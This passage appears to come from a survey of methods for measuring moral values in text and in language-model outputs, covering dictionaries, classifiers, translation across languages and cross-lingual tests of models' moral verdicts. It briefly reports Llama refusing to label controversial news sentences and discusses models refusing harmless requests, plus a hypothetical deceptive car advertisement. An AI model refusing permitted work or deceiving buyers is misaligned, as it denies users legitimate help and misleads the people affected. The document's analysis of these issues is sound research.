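Word counting assumes that every listed word is evidence for its foundation. The *MoVa* researchers trained a classifier that could drop this assumption. For each foundation, it recorded which of the words in version 2.0 appeared in a text and learned from human labels how much weight to give each one. A positive weight means that the word makes the foundation more likely, and a negative weight means that it makes it less likely. In this kind of classifier (logistic regression), a weight of w multiplies the odds by e to the power of w:

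| Foundation | Word | Weight | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | steal | 1.395 | 4.0 |
| Fairness | stealing | −0.285 | 0.75 |
| Loyalty | traitor | 2.145 | 8.5 |
| Loyalty | belong | −0.121 | 0.89 |
| Sanctity | sacred | 1.623 | 5.1 |
| Sanctity | disease | −0.468 | 0.63 |

Some of the negative weights are easy to explain. "Disease" is on the sanctity list because the foundation covers contamination, but people who mention a disease are usually talking about illness. Swear words are also on the list, and the strongest of them had a weight of −0.590, presumably because people swear about many subjects. The difference between "steal" and "stealing" is harder to explain and may be partly due to chance. Many other negative weights, such as −0.051 for "altruism" under care, are too close to zero to mean much.

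A dictionary would count all these words equally, so a comment about catching a disease would score as high on sanctity as one about a sacred place. Learned weights help, but they depend on the training texts. "Disease" might well get a positive weight if the weights were learned from religious sermons.

*MoVa* reports better results from asking a language model which foundations a text involved. An earlier study asked GPT-4 about one foundation at a time and got F1 scores on Reddit comments of 0.21 for authority and 0.14 for sanctity. About 19 per cent of the comments concerned authority and 10 per cent sanctity, so these scores are close to what guessing would produce. Asking about all five foundations in one prompt raised them to 0.43 and 0.38. Adding words from the experts' dictionaries to the prompt brought no significant improvement.

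A prompted model can also handle a new category once it is added to the prompt. When the researchers added liberty, a proposed sixth foundation, the model made one error on the scenarios and reached an F1 of 0.97. These scenarios were written to be clear examples, so ordinary text would be harder. However, a model's labels are less transparent than a word count.

### From what people write to what they value

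Agreement with human coders shows whether a dictionary correctly identifies what a text is about. A value test must also measure something about the person who wrote it. Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues tried to do this for Schwartz's ten values in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*. They assumed that writing is a form of behaviour and that people who mention a value in their writing are expressing it.

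They refined and tested their dictionary of more than 1,000 terms on 526 million words written by about 182,000 people, including Facebook updates, blogs, essays and books. Some of the writers had filled in a value questionnaire. For seven of the ten values, the text scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at about 0.1 to 0.4.

The type of text made a difference. *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2022) reports that correlations between text and questionnaire scores for the same value ranged from 0.10 to 0.16 for Facebook updates and from 0.12 to 0.31 for essays. The essay writers had been asked to describe their values, a task similar to filling in the questionnaire. Even at a correlation of 0.31, the text scores account for only about 10 per cent of the variation in the questionnaire scores.

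Fischer and colleagues then applied the dictionary to stories. In two studies, 106 and 152 people wrote about events in their own lives, and in a third, 150 people made up stories in response to ambiguous material. The average correlations between the dictionary scores and answers to a value questionnaire were 0.07, 0.12 and 0.01. Fischer and colleagues consider the results for life stories consistent with earlier ones, and they are consistent with those for Facebook updates. But correlations this small are of little use for judging any one person's values.

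The stories did not reproduce Schwartz's circle either, although they still showed a broad division between personal and social values. Earlier texts had fitted the theory better, but they too tended to place hedonism close to benevolence, which is four steps away on the circle. One reason may be that a story usually describes a single event. Someone can pursue achievement at work and benevolence at home, but a story about an exam will show only the first. Achievement was more prominent in the stories than in the questionnaires. One of the two tasks in the first study was to describe a great challenge, which invites people to write about success.

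A low correlation with a questionnaire doesn't prove that the text scores are wrong, because the questionnaire could be the weaker measure. Ponizovskiy and colleagues describe a study in which more than 700 people wrote one essay about their values and another about what they had done in the past week. Themes from the first essay predicted the themes of the second better than scores on Schwartz's survey did. This suggests that people's own words contain information that the survey misses. However, the same people wrote both essays, so the themes could be related because of writing habits rather than values. Records of what the participants did would be a better test.

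### Naming a value and acting on it

Scoring a model's output with a dictionary also assumes that mentioning a value expresses it. Suppose a user wants to sell a car with worn brakes and asks two models for an advertisement. The first writes, "Fair, honest ads build trust. This car runs perfectly." The second writes, "This car runs well, but its brakes are worn." Version 2.0 lists "fair", "honest" and "trust" under fairness, so the first reply scores 3/9, or 0.33, and the second scores 0. These scores rank the models in the wrong order, because the first reply deceives the buyer and the second discloses the worn brakes.

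Refusals cause a similar problem. A model that declines a request because it is "illegal" and "harmful" gains points for authority and care, since all three main dictionaries contain both words. It gains the same points even if the request was harmless and the refusal was a mistake. A model that often explains itself in moral terms will therefore appear to have stronger values than one that gives safe and considerate answers without them.

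Human writers can also praise a value they don't act on, but in assistants this has an additional cause, because developers train them to write in a particular style. If a developer trained a model to leave out moral commentary, its dictionary scores would fall even if it made the same decisions. The scores can still be useful for studying style, for example whether a new version moralises more than the old one.

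Some researchers also use the dictionary words to score other words. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with the one-sentence justifications that models give for their answers. For each foundation, it subtracts the average embedding of the vice words from that of the virtue words, which gives a line running from, say, cruelty to kindness. It then measures how closely each word in the justification aligns with this line and averages the squared differences from a baseline. If the baseline is 0.1, a word at 0.3 and a word at −0.1 each have a squared difference of 0.04, so words for cruelty can raise the score as much as words for kindness.

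Unlike plain counting, this method can score a sentence that contains no listed word. But it still measures the wording of a model's justification. Two models that made opposite choices could get the same score for care if both wrote about suffering, so their choices would have to be scored separately.

### How much of the output a list matches

A dictionary can also fail to match most of what models write. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed models pictures of the same person in different religious, national and economic settings and asked what values that person held. The models mostly answered with lists of values, such as "resilience, family, tradition". An existing word list matched 229,489 of the 590,352 terms, or 38.9 per cent. Coverage ranged from 26.7 to 76.4 per cent depending on the model, the setting and the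 kind of values requested.

Researchers designed the list to study stereotypes, sorting words by whether they describe someone as warm (sociable or moral) or competent (able or assertive). A dictionary built to measure values might match more of the terms. The figure also counts each distinct term once for every combination of model, setting and kind of values, however often the model used it. If common terms were more likely to be on the list, the list would cover a larger share of what the models wrote than the figure indicates.

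Low coverage still makes the results harder to interpret, because the study calculated warmth only from the terms that matched. For one model, Qwen3.6-27B, 71 per cent of the matched ethical values were warm when the person appeared in a low-income setting, compared with 43 per cent in a high-income one. If the list matched 39 per cent of the terms in both settings, the true share of warm terms could be anywhere from 28 to 89 per cent in the low-income setting and from 17 to 78 per cent in the high-income one. The difference may well be real, but the matched terms alone aren't enough to establish it. Human raters could check by judging whether the terms in a random sample of the unmatched ones are warm.

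## Moving items and word lists into another language

Researchers developed most moral dictionaries, labelled texts and classifiers for English. Someone who wants to score Japanese blogs or Chinese news for moral content has four main options:

- translate an English dictionary and count its words in the local texts;
- translate the texts into English and run English tools on them;
- build a dictionary that includes the local language's own moral words;
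- train a multilingual language model on labelled English texts, then apply it to the local ones.

Only a local dictionary adds moral words that English lacks, and even its makers usually sort those words into the moral foundations.

### From 324 English entries to 718 Japanese ones

Matsuo and three colleagues translated the 324 words and word stems of the original Moral Foundations Dictionary. Matsuo, Sasahara and colleagues (2019), in *Development and validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary*, describe five steps:

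1. A program looked up the common English words that contain each stem and found 891.
2. The researchers removed 58 words that had nothing to do with morality.
3. A program collected every translation that an online dictionary offered for the remaining words, which produced 2,044 Japanese words.
4. The researchers kept the translations that occur most often in two large collections of Japanese text, up to ten for each stem and five for each whole word.
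5. They merged related forms, dropped words that did not translate back into the right English ones, and assigned the rest to foundations.

The final step took the most judgment, because one Japanese word often translates English words from different foundations. For example, *mamoru* can mean "protect", "defend" and "guard", which belong to care, but also "obey", which belongs to authority. Three native speakers decided that protection was its core meaning and listed it under care alone. A sentence about obeying school rules can therefore raise a text's care score without changing its authority score.

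Other entries repeat odd choices from the English list. *Kojin* ("individual") counts as a sign of disloyalty because "individual" does in English. But *kojin* is also the first part of the ordinary Japanese term for personal information, so a privacy notice could score as disloyal.

The finished dictionary has 129 words for respecting authority and 98 for loyalty, compared with 51 for care and 42 for fairness. Matsuo and colleagues suggest that this reflects the importance of hierarchy and group harmony in Japan. However, all the words come from translating an English list, so the counts also depend on how many authority words that list contained and how many translations the online dictionary gave for each.

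To validate the dictionary, the researchers had 386 Japanese people read short explanations of the five foundations and list situations that followed or violated each one, which produced 16,033 sentences. In the sentences about each foundation, words from that foundation's category were more frequent than words from any other, after an adjustment for category size. This shows that the categories broadly work in Japanese, but the test was easy because participants had just read a description of each foundation and could repeat its vocabulary. An average over thousands of sentences also can't show how often the dictionary classifies a single text correctly.

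The same people also filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. If the dictionary measures how much someone cares about a foundation, people with high questionnaire scores should use more of its words. These are the correlations between the questionnaire scores and two simple counts:

| Foundation | Dictionary words used | All words written |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.11 | 0.20 |
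| Loyalty | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Authority | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Purity | 0.06 | 0.22 |

For every foundation, the length of a person's answer predicted their questionnaire score better than the number of dictionary words in it. For loyalty, authority and purity, the correlation between dictionary words and scores was indistinguishable from zero. Matsuo and colleagues think that these three foundations may vary more between cultures and that the questionnaire may measure them badly in Japan. That is possible, but answer length did correlate with the same people's scores on the same questionnaire, so the dictionary is probably part of the cause too.

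Researchers have since used the Japanese and English dictionaries to compare the two languages on social media. *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* used the original English dictionary rather than newer ones so that the two lists would be equivalent. Sharing an origin doesn't make them equivalent, as *mamoru* shows. If English and Japanese speakers wrote about obedience equally often, the Japanese texts could still score lower on authority and higher on care. This is the same problem as unequal intercepts in a questionnaire.

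### European versions and official translations

Similar dictionaries exist for several European languages, including Portuguese (*A Moral Foundations Dictionary for European Portuguese*, 2023). *Broadening the study of morality in multiparty settings through a novel dictionary* (2024) presents French, German, Italian and Spanish versions, translated with a partly automatic procedure, and applies them to party manifestos from 31 elections in nine European party systems.

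Researchers validated translated versions of the English word list on documents that exist in formal translations. If a document makes the same moral appeals in every language, its versions should get similar scores. This check saves time and money because nobody has to label any texts, but it can only show that the translated list behaves like the English one. If both lists count the word for "disease" as a sign of sanctity, they will give a public health report similar but wrong scores.

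### A Chinese dictionary with Chinese words

The first Chinese versions were also translations. Wu, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *Introduction and Preliminary Analysis of the Chinese Version of the Moral Foundations*, adapted the original dictionary and reported good reliability, but left it to later studies to test whether the categories are valid and predict anything.

*C-MFD 2.0* (2023) extended the existing Chinese translation with moral words that had no counterpart in the English lists, taken from a large Chinese dictionary. Four experts sorted the words over four rounds, and 202 crowd coders then helped validate the result. The researchers judged it acceptable at detecting the five foundations in Chinese texts, and they also proposed several candidates for new foundations. They could hardly have found these candidates with a translated list alone, because it contains only words that English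 speakers had already connected with one of the five.

### Testing the options on Chinese texts

Cheng and Hale (2026), in *Beyond English*, compared all four options. Cheng had also helped to develop the Chinese dictionary, so he had no obvious reason to want it to fail. The main tests used two sets of Chinese texts:

- 1,453 scenarios that 202 native speakers wrote to illustrate the foundations, from the project that produced the dictionary;
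- about 1,500 sentences from Chinese news websites.

To test translation, Cheng and Hale translated the texts into English with Google Translate and scored them with several English tools. Of these tools, Mformer, the classifier that had beaten word counting in English, did best on news. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, first with a prompt and three examples, then after fine-tuning (further training) on English posts and news that people had labelled with the foundations. One version was also fine-tuned on machine translations of these texts into Chinese.

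The F1 scores below are averages across the foundations, weighted by how common each one is. Random guessing would score 0.21 on the scenarios and 0.27 on the news.

| Method | F1, scenarios | F1, news | News sentences labelled | Correct, of all news sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese dictionary | 0.73 | 0.43 | 64% | 29% |
| Mformer on English translations | 0.69 | 0.47 | 100% | 50% |
| Llama, prompt only | 0.69 | 0.53 | 80% | 43% |
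| Llama, fine-tuned on English | 0.82 | 0.65 | 62% | 41% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on English and translations | 0.82 | 0.74 | 72% | 54% |

The Chinese dictionary did well on the scenarios and badly on the news. People who set out to illustrate loyalty will probably use words like "loyal" or "betray", whereas a journalist can describe a loyal act without such words. Validating a dictionary on texts that people wrote to fit its categories, as the Japanese team also did, therefore overstates how well it will work in use.

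The F1 scores cover only the sentences that a method labelled, and Llama left many unlabelled, partly because it refused to process controversial material. Every sentence in the test had a correct label, so a missing answer counts as a failure. The last column therefore multiplies accuracy by coverage to give the share of all sentences that each method labelled correctly. By this measure, the best version of Llama leads Mformer by only four percentage points on the news and falls well behind on the scenarios, with 45 per cent correct compared with 69 per cent. Llama may still be the better choice for a researcher who can set aside the unlabelled texts, but not for one who wants to know how common each concern is, because the texts it skips may differ from the rest.

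The scoring was also lenient, because a method could name more than one foundation and was counted as right if any of them matched. Llama's prompt allowed up to three, and picking three of the five at random would be right 60 per cent of the time.

Counting only yes answers, XLM-T, a smaller multilingual model trained on the English labels, had an average F1 of 0.31 on the news, and Mformer did better on care, fairness and sanctity. XLM-T's overall F1 of 0.63 was higher than Mformer's, but Cheng and Hale trained it as five separate yes-or-no classifiers, and the overall score also counts correct no answers, which are easy when most sentences don't involve a given foundation. Training XLM-T on Chinese labels as well helped, but it took about 1,600 labelled sentences to reach an overall F1 of 0.70 and 4,900 to reach 0.80.

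### Loyalty below chance

Mformer scored 0.21 on loyalty in the translated news, below the 0.23 expected from guessing. Cheng and Hale attribute this to cultural nuance lost in translation, and they found several examples. Google Translate gave a literal translation of an idiom for staging an accident to claim compensation, which lost the reference to fraud. In another sentence, a phrase that meant favouring someone became "look towards".

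Translation can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mformer scored 0.71 on loyalty in the scenarios, which went through the same translator. The scenarios' labels came from the foundations their writers started with, while the news labels came from a different set of values.

Three native speakers had originally labelled the news sentences with eight of China's official "core socialist values": civility, justice, equality, rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Cheng and Hale then had five native speakers with postgraduate degrees assign the categories of action in that scheme to the five foundations, and used the majority choice. The correct answers therefore depend on mapping a state's list of values onto an American theory. Civility had to go under one of the foundations, although none is about public manners. An early version of the paper, *Beyond English*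 (2025), acknowledges that this mapping may have lost cultural information.

One of the four websites is a government site about civility, and another publishes patriotic news for young people. Sentences from these sites show what officials want to praise, which may differ from what Chinese people write about in private.

### Care or authority

Cheng and Hale read 100 of the sentences that the methods had mislabelled, concentrating on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Llama recognised idioms better than the translation-based method did, but it often disagreed with the Chinese coders about which foundation a sentence belonged to:

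| Subject of the sentence | Chinese coders | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting and looking after one's elders | Authority | Care |
| Government and officials | Loyalty | Authority or fairness |
| Corrupt politicians and model civil servants | Sanctity | Rarely sanctity |

Language may explain the disagreement about sanctity. A common Chinese word for an official who takes no bribes, *lianjie*, contains the character for "clean". English speakers also talk about clean politicians, but the American annotators whose labels trained Llama may have connected corruption with fairness instead.

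Filial piety is the clearest case of distortion. Llama detected and labeled the concern, so a researcher who didn't read Chinese would see nothing wrong in the output. If that researcher compared Chinese and American news, the Chinese articles would appear to contain more compassion and less deference than Chinese readers find in them.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the error. It included instructions to answer as a native Chinese speaker and consider the cultural context, but it defined authority through leadership, deference to "prestigious authority figures" and respect for traditions, without mentioning parents. Its definition of care mentioned attachment, kindness and nurturance, which all fit a son who feeds his sick mother. Adding "respect for parents and elders" to the definition of authority would be an easy way to test how much of the error came from the prompt.

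The coders may also have been wrong. Psychologists who study filial piety separate care given out of gratitude from obedience to a parent's rank, and only the second is clearly about authority. Because the coders assigned whole categories of action to foundations, their label may not fit a particular sentence. Either label alone loses something. Allowing both would help, but Llama could have given both and often named only care.

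### English posts in Polish

A second study, Skórski's *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Skórski had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish to create training data for a language that had none. People had already labelled the posts with the moral foundations. The translation cost about 200 dollars.

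Skórski then trained one simple classifier on the English posts and another on the Polish ones, using the same labels and multilingual embeddings for both. Skórski compared them by AUROC (also called AUC), the share of pairs in which a post with a given label scores higher than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
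|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

Most of the losses are about 0.01 to 0.02. A loss of 0.02 means the classifier misranks two more of every hundred pairs of posts. The loss also stayed below 0.02 in the examples where Skórski retrained an entire language model instead of a simple classifier.

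Other checks supported the same conclusion. The embeddings of each post and its translation had an average similarity of 0.89, and a Claude model that reviewed about 200 translations from each of the ten collections found no problems in 94.6 per cent of them. The review is the weakest of these checks, because the reviewer and the translator came from the same family of models and could share blind spots. The classifiers don't have this problem, but the Twitter result has a different one, because Skórski told the translator to leave hashtags in English and some of the moral vocabulary therefore survived without being translated.

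Scores for authority fell the most in both sources, dropping from 0.875 to 0.828 in tweets about the slogan "All Lives Matter". Skórski attributes this to real differences in how Polish speakers express authority, but the study can't establish that because it includes no posts or labels from Polish speakers. The translations may instead have weakened some of the cues that the English classifier relied on. Skórski notes that having native speakers relabel a sample would help settle the question.

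### Exporting and importing moral content

The two studies appear to contradict each other because they test different things. Skórski tested whether moral content carries over from English into another language. The posts were originally in English, and American categories fitted them well enough for annotators to apply. A post that tells people to respect their elders and follow the values that built the nation still mentions elders and values in Polish, so a classifier can recover the label "authority". The test did not require checking whether a Polish reader would choose that label.

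The Chinese news sentences tested importing, which here meant using English tools and categories to capture what writers had thought worth saying in Chinese. Even a perfect translation wouldn't guarantee success, since Llama was given the original Chinese and still classified filial piety as care.

Cheng and Hale's results partly support this explanation. The best version of Llama scored 0.86 on 90 short scenarios that psychologists had written in English and native speakers had carefully translated. It scored 0.82 on the scenarios by Chinese writers and 0.74 on the news. Chinese authorship alone therefore made little difference when the writers were illustrating the foundations, but performance dropped on the news, which was not written with the foundations in mind.

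The studies also differ in ways unrelated to exporting or importing. Google's basic translation service translates less well than a 2026 language model with detailed instructions, and better translation very likely fixed some of the idioms. Skórski also compared Polish with English under otherwise equal conditions, whereas Cheng and Hale had no English version of the news test. A cleaner experiment would have Polish speakers label two samples, one of translated American posts and one of posts first written in Polish. If a classifier trained on the translations did well on the first sample and badly on the second, the problem would lie in importing.

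*HistoiresMorales* (2025) translated 12,000 short stories about moral norms from English into French and adapted names and activities to a French setting. These changes remove distractions that could affect a model's answers. But the norms still come from the English collection, so any moral concern its writers didn't think of is also missing from the French version. High scores on such a test would show that a model can apply those norms in French, but not that it understands French morality.

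### Labelling local texts directly

Researchers can have local speakers label local texts instead of importing labels from another language. Rehbein, Reinig and Ponzetto, in *Moral Framing in Politics (MFiP)*, did this with German parliamentary debates. *MFTCXplain* (2025) covers tweets in four languages, including a sample from when one of Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro's justice ministers resigned. Both still use the moral foundations as categories, so local annotators can correct a label that English speakers would get wrong, but they can't record a concern that falls outside those categories.

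Fine-tuning on a small number of local labels can even lower a model's scores. When Cheng and Hale fine-tuned Llama on up to 1,000 Chinese labels, its scores for care, fairness and sanctity fell at first and never fully recovered.

English labels also carry risks. In a repeat of the experiment with 492 Italian tweets about immigration, Llama had an F1 of 0.46 with an English prompt and no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on English labels lowered this to 0.39, and adding Italian translations lowered it to 0.27. Its score for loyalty fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Cheng and Hale suspect that the training strengthened an American reading of the foundations, and note that Catholicism has shaped what Italians mean by sanctity.

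The overall decline is less clear because the original model skipped a quarter of the tweets, while the fine-tuned models labelled them all. If skipped tweets count as errors, the original got 36 per cent right, the model trained on English labels 44 per cent, and the one with added translations 37 per cent. The steep drop on loyalty is harder to explain by skipped tweets.

Languages with little written material online are likely to fare worse than Chinese, Italian or Polish. Cheng and Hale cite research showing that machine translation into Tamil often mishandles specialised terms and words with several meanings, and moral words often have several. Skórski expects the Polish result to extend to other Slavic languages because Polish grammar is unusually complex. But a model's skill in a language also depends on how much text in that language it was trained on, and there is far more Polish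 online than Sorbian, another Slavic language. Labelled data are also scarce. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), a test of how well language models recognise the moral foundations, used only English texts because its researchers lacked suitable data from other cultures.

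## Asking the same model in different languages

A language model's value scores often change when researchers give it the same test in another language. The translated item may mean something different, as "immoral" does when translated as *bu daode*. The model may also reason differently when it writes in the other language, or it may react to that language in a way other models don't. Most tests change the language of the item and the reasoning together, so researchers can't tell these causes apart.

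### Crossing the two languages

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, switched the two separately. They had models judge whether the narrator of a story had acted wrongly, in four conditions. These are the percentages of stories in which Ernie 4.5, a Chinese model, condemned the narrator:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
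| Story in English | 54.9 | 33.7 |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4 | 30.9 |

An ordinary test covers only the top left and bottom right cells, so it would show a drop of 24 points and leave the cause open. To find the effect of the story's language, the researchers compared the two cells in each column and averaged the differences, ignoring their direction. For the reasoning language, they did the same with the rows:

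story effect = (|57.4 − 54.9| + |30.9 − 33.7|) / 2 = 2.65 points

reasoning effect = (|33.7 − 54.9| + |30.9 − 57.4|) / 2 = 23.85 points

The stories were 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Language models translated each set into the other language. Nine of the 13 models completed all four conditions. Two of the others, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to.

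Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 points on the Reddit stories and 6.9 on the Chinese ones, compared with story effects of 3.5 and 3.3. Reasoning in Chinese mostly made the models more lenient. When only the reasoning language changed, about two-thirds of the Reddit verdicts that flipped went from condemning the narrator to excusing them.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Averaging the percentages published for the individual models gives 11.3 and 7.2 points for the Reddit stories and 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese ones. The reasoning effect is larger in either calculation. Some entries are hard to reconcile, however. Grok-4's share of condemning verdicts moves by about 19 points with the reasoning language, yet only 12 per cent of its verdicts reportedly changed.

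These averages also hide changes that cancel out. If translation changes ten verdicts from "wrong" to "not wrong" and ten others the opposite way, the percentage stays the same. Changing the story's language altered about 18 per cent of individual verdicts on the Reddit stories, the same as changing the reasoning language. On the Chinese stories it altered 16 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the reasoning language. Translating a story therefore affects individual verdicts about as much as changing the reasoning language does, but it doesn't shift them in a consistent direction.

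The wording of the question stayed the same in all four conditions, so a badly translated word for "wrong" in the question can't explain the results. But a model that reasons in Chinese still has to pick a Chinese word for "wrong", and the design can't show whether that choice affects the verdict.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much each moral foundation in a story influenced a model's verdicts. The foundations kept nearly the same order of importance in both languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, so the researchers conclude that models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. This analysis can only detect changes among the categories it includes. Because the Reddit stories were mostly about families and the Chinese ones about workplaces and officials, the team added a category by splitting authority into family authority, which they link to *xiao* (filial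 piety), and institutional authority. The split gave filial piety nearly its own category but barely improved predictions (AUC rose from 0.764 to 0.768 in English).

### What an instruction to think in Chinese changes

To control the reasoning language, the researchers told each model, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." This assigns an identity as well as a language, and Ernie's results suggest that the identity matters. On the Chinese-language versions of the Chinese dilemmas, Ernie always reasoned in Chinese, even when told to be an English speaker who thinks in English. It condemned 43.6 per cent of the narrators under that instruction, compared with 31.5 per cent when told to be a Chinese speaker. Since the reasoning language was the same, the instruction probably caused the difference.

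When told to reason in English about Chinese stories, six of the nine models did so more than 90 per cent of the time. Among these six, the reasoning effect falls to 5.2 points and the story effect is 3.5, a much smaller gap than in the headline figures.

Assigning a model a nationality can change its moral judgments of the same text. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model judge 500 question-and-answer pairs while playing people from ten countries. No two personas agreed on 90 per cent or more of the pairs, and the German and Arab personas agreed on fewer than 70 per cent. Because every persona judged the same texts, differences in translation or vocabulary cannot explain the disagreement.

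That experiment was preparation for X-Value, a benchmark of 4,750 question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages. It tests whether a model can recognise answers that express unacceptable values, not which values the model holds. The 17 models tested were more accurate in some languages than in others. But the questions came from online platforms in each language, so the gaps may reflect the topics people discuss there as well as the models' command of the language.

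In a test with 30 stories, Li and colleagues tried to remove the persona by telling three models to answer in Chinese but apply the standards they would use in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50 to 37 per cent for Ernie, from 29 to 25 per cent for Qwen and from 12 to 8 per cent for Claude. For Qwen and Claude, the drop was one story each. Some of the effect seems to remain despite the instruction, but 30 stories are too few to measure how much.

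The length of the reasoning is another possible cause. The models' Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but the models may also have considered less before reaching a verdict.

A model may also treat the language of a prompt as a clue about where the user lives. In one of the Reddit stories, which never mentions China, a couple who had lost their home moved in with relatives and showered together, and the narrator asked them to stop. When everything was in English, a model condemned the narrator for burdening guests who were already under great stress. When everything was in Chinese, it sided with the narrator, partly because shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese families.

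Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, found that the language of a question affects which culture a model's ordinary advice reflects. They wrote 20 questions on subjects such as health and business, left out anything that pointed to a culture, and put them to five open models in six languages. They then translated all the answers into English and had another model guess which culture each reflected. It usually picked the one associated with the language of the question.

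These questions contained no moral terms, and translation into English removed most of the original vocabulary, so differences in value words are an unlikely explanation. The judge may have relied on local details or traces of translation. A model that takes a Hindi question to be about life in India may give different advice without holding different values. Bilingual people also judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a fault.

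### Bribes and taxes in nine languages

In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) tested a specific explanation for why a model's answers differ between languages. People who live with corrupt officials may come to talk about bribery more forgivingly, and a model could learn this from their texts. If so, the model's answers should differ most between languages when a story depends on whether institutions work.

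Six models rated how acceptable an action was, from 1 to 5, in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali. In one story, a driver pays a police officer to drop a false charge. An explicit version says that contesting such charges rarely succeeds, while an ambiguous version says that outcomes vary. Control stories had nothing to do with institutions. In one of them, a person pretends to be ill to avoid a friend's party. For each story, Powdthavee averaged the ratings in each language and calculated the standard deviation of the nine averages.

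The first study used only explicit and control stories, and answers varied between languages about equally for both (0.188 and 0.200). The second study added ambiguous versions, and its main preregistered prediction was that answers to these would vary more than answers to the explicit ones. They did on average (0.18 versus 0.15), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The ambiguous stories produced significantly more variation than the controls, but the explicit stories did not. Powdthavee suggests that training gives models a uniform response to openly described corruption, and that differences between languages appear when a story is ambiguous.

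Translation could also explain why the ambiguous stories varied more across languages. The explicit and control results combine two translations of each story, one literal and one more natural, but the ambiguous stories had only a literal one. If the quirks of a single translation typically shift a language's average rating by 0.2, averaging two independent translations would reduce the shift to 0.2/√2, or about 0.14. The ambiguous stories could therefore vary more even if institutions made no difference. The bias may be smaller, because the natural translations varied more than the literal ones in the first study. The control stories in the first study also varied more than the ambiguous stories in the second, which complicates the comparison.

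Powdthavee then tested whether answers differed more between languages whose speakers live under less similar institutions. Across all nine languages, the correlation was 0.16 and not significant. It rose to 0.52 without Chinese, but Powdthavee decided to exclude Chinese after seeing the data and treats the result as a hypothesis for another study. Answers were most permissive in Hindi, although Bengali had the lowest score on the corruption index.

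One result clearly depends on the model. In the first study, DeepSeek rated the institutional stories 2.36 on average in Mandarin, while four Western models averaged 2.84. In English, the gap was about half as large (2.71 and 2.94). All the models read the same Mandarin text, so the translation alone can't have caused DeepSeek's stricter ratings. Powdthavee attributes them to content moderation in China.

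The explicit and ambiguous versions vary the wording within each language, but they also change the facts. Paying a corrupt officer is easier to excuse if the courts offer no help, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

### Moral words in the story

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked at wording more directly in *One Model, Many Morals*. They gave 13 open models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They scored the moral words in each dilemma with translated versions of the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, then tested how well these scores predicted whether a model would call the action permissible.

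The same kind of wording predicted different verdicts in different languages. In English, Russian and Chinese, models were more likely to permit an action when the text contained more care and fairness words, and less likely when it contained more words for loyalty, authority or sanctity. In Spanish, authority words were associated with permission and fairness words with refusal. In Hindi, loyalty words were strongly associated with permission.

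This is an association, because nobody changed the words to see whether the verdicts would change. A text full of care words may simply describe a kinder act. That can't fully explain the differences between languages, since this analysis used translations of the same dilemmas, but the dictionaries might. A translated dictionary can put a word under the wrong foundation, as the Japanese one did with *mamoru*. A stronger test would replace a listed word with an unlisted near-synonym and ask the model again.

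Farid and colleagues also compared models with people, using dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged. The models' F1 scores averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If the right answers are evenly split between two options, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33. The Hindi average therefore suggests that the models were failing at the task, and a weak grasp of a language can easily look like a difference in values.

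The team also searched OLMo 2's public training data for texts that shared phrases with the model's answers. Only about 3 per cent of its English output matched training texts word for word. For English answers, 97 per cent of the matched web pages were in English, and for Chinese answers, 89 per cent were in Chinese. This suggests that switching languages can change which texts a model draws on as well as which words it uses, though shared phrases don't prove that a page influenced an answer.

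### Two earlier questionnaire studies

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire to four models in eight languages, 100 times in each. The items came from the questionnaire's official translations. Aksoy grouped English, French, Spanish and Russian as Western and Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese as Eastern. These are some of the average scores for two of the models, on a scale from 1 to 5:

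| Foundation | GPT-4o mini, Western | GPT-4o mini, Eastern | Mistral NeMo, Western | Mistral NeMo, Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.64 | 4.27 | 3.97 | 3.13 |
| Equality | 2.59 | 3.08 | 2.66 | 2.40 |
| Authority | 3.59 | 3.81 | 3.26 | 2.99 |

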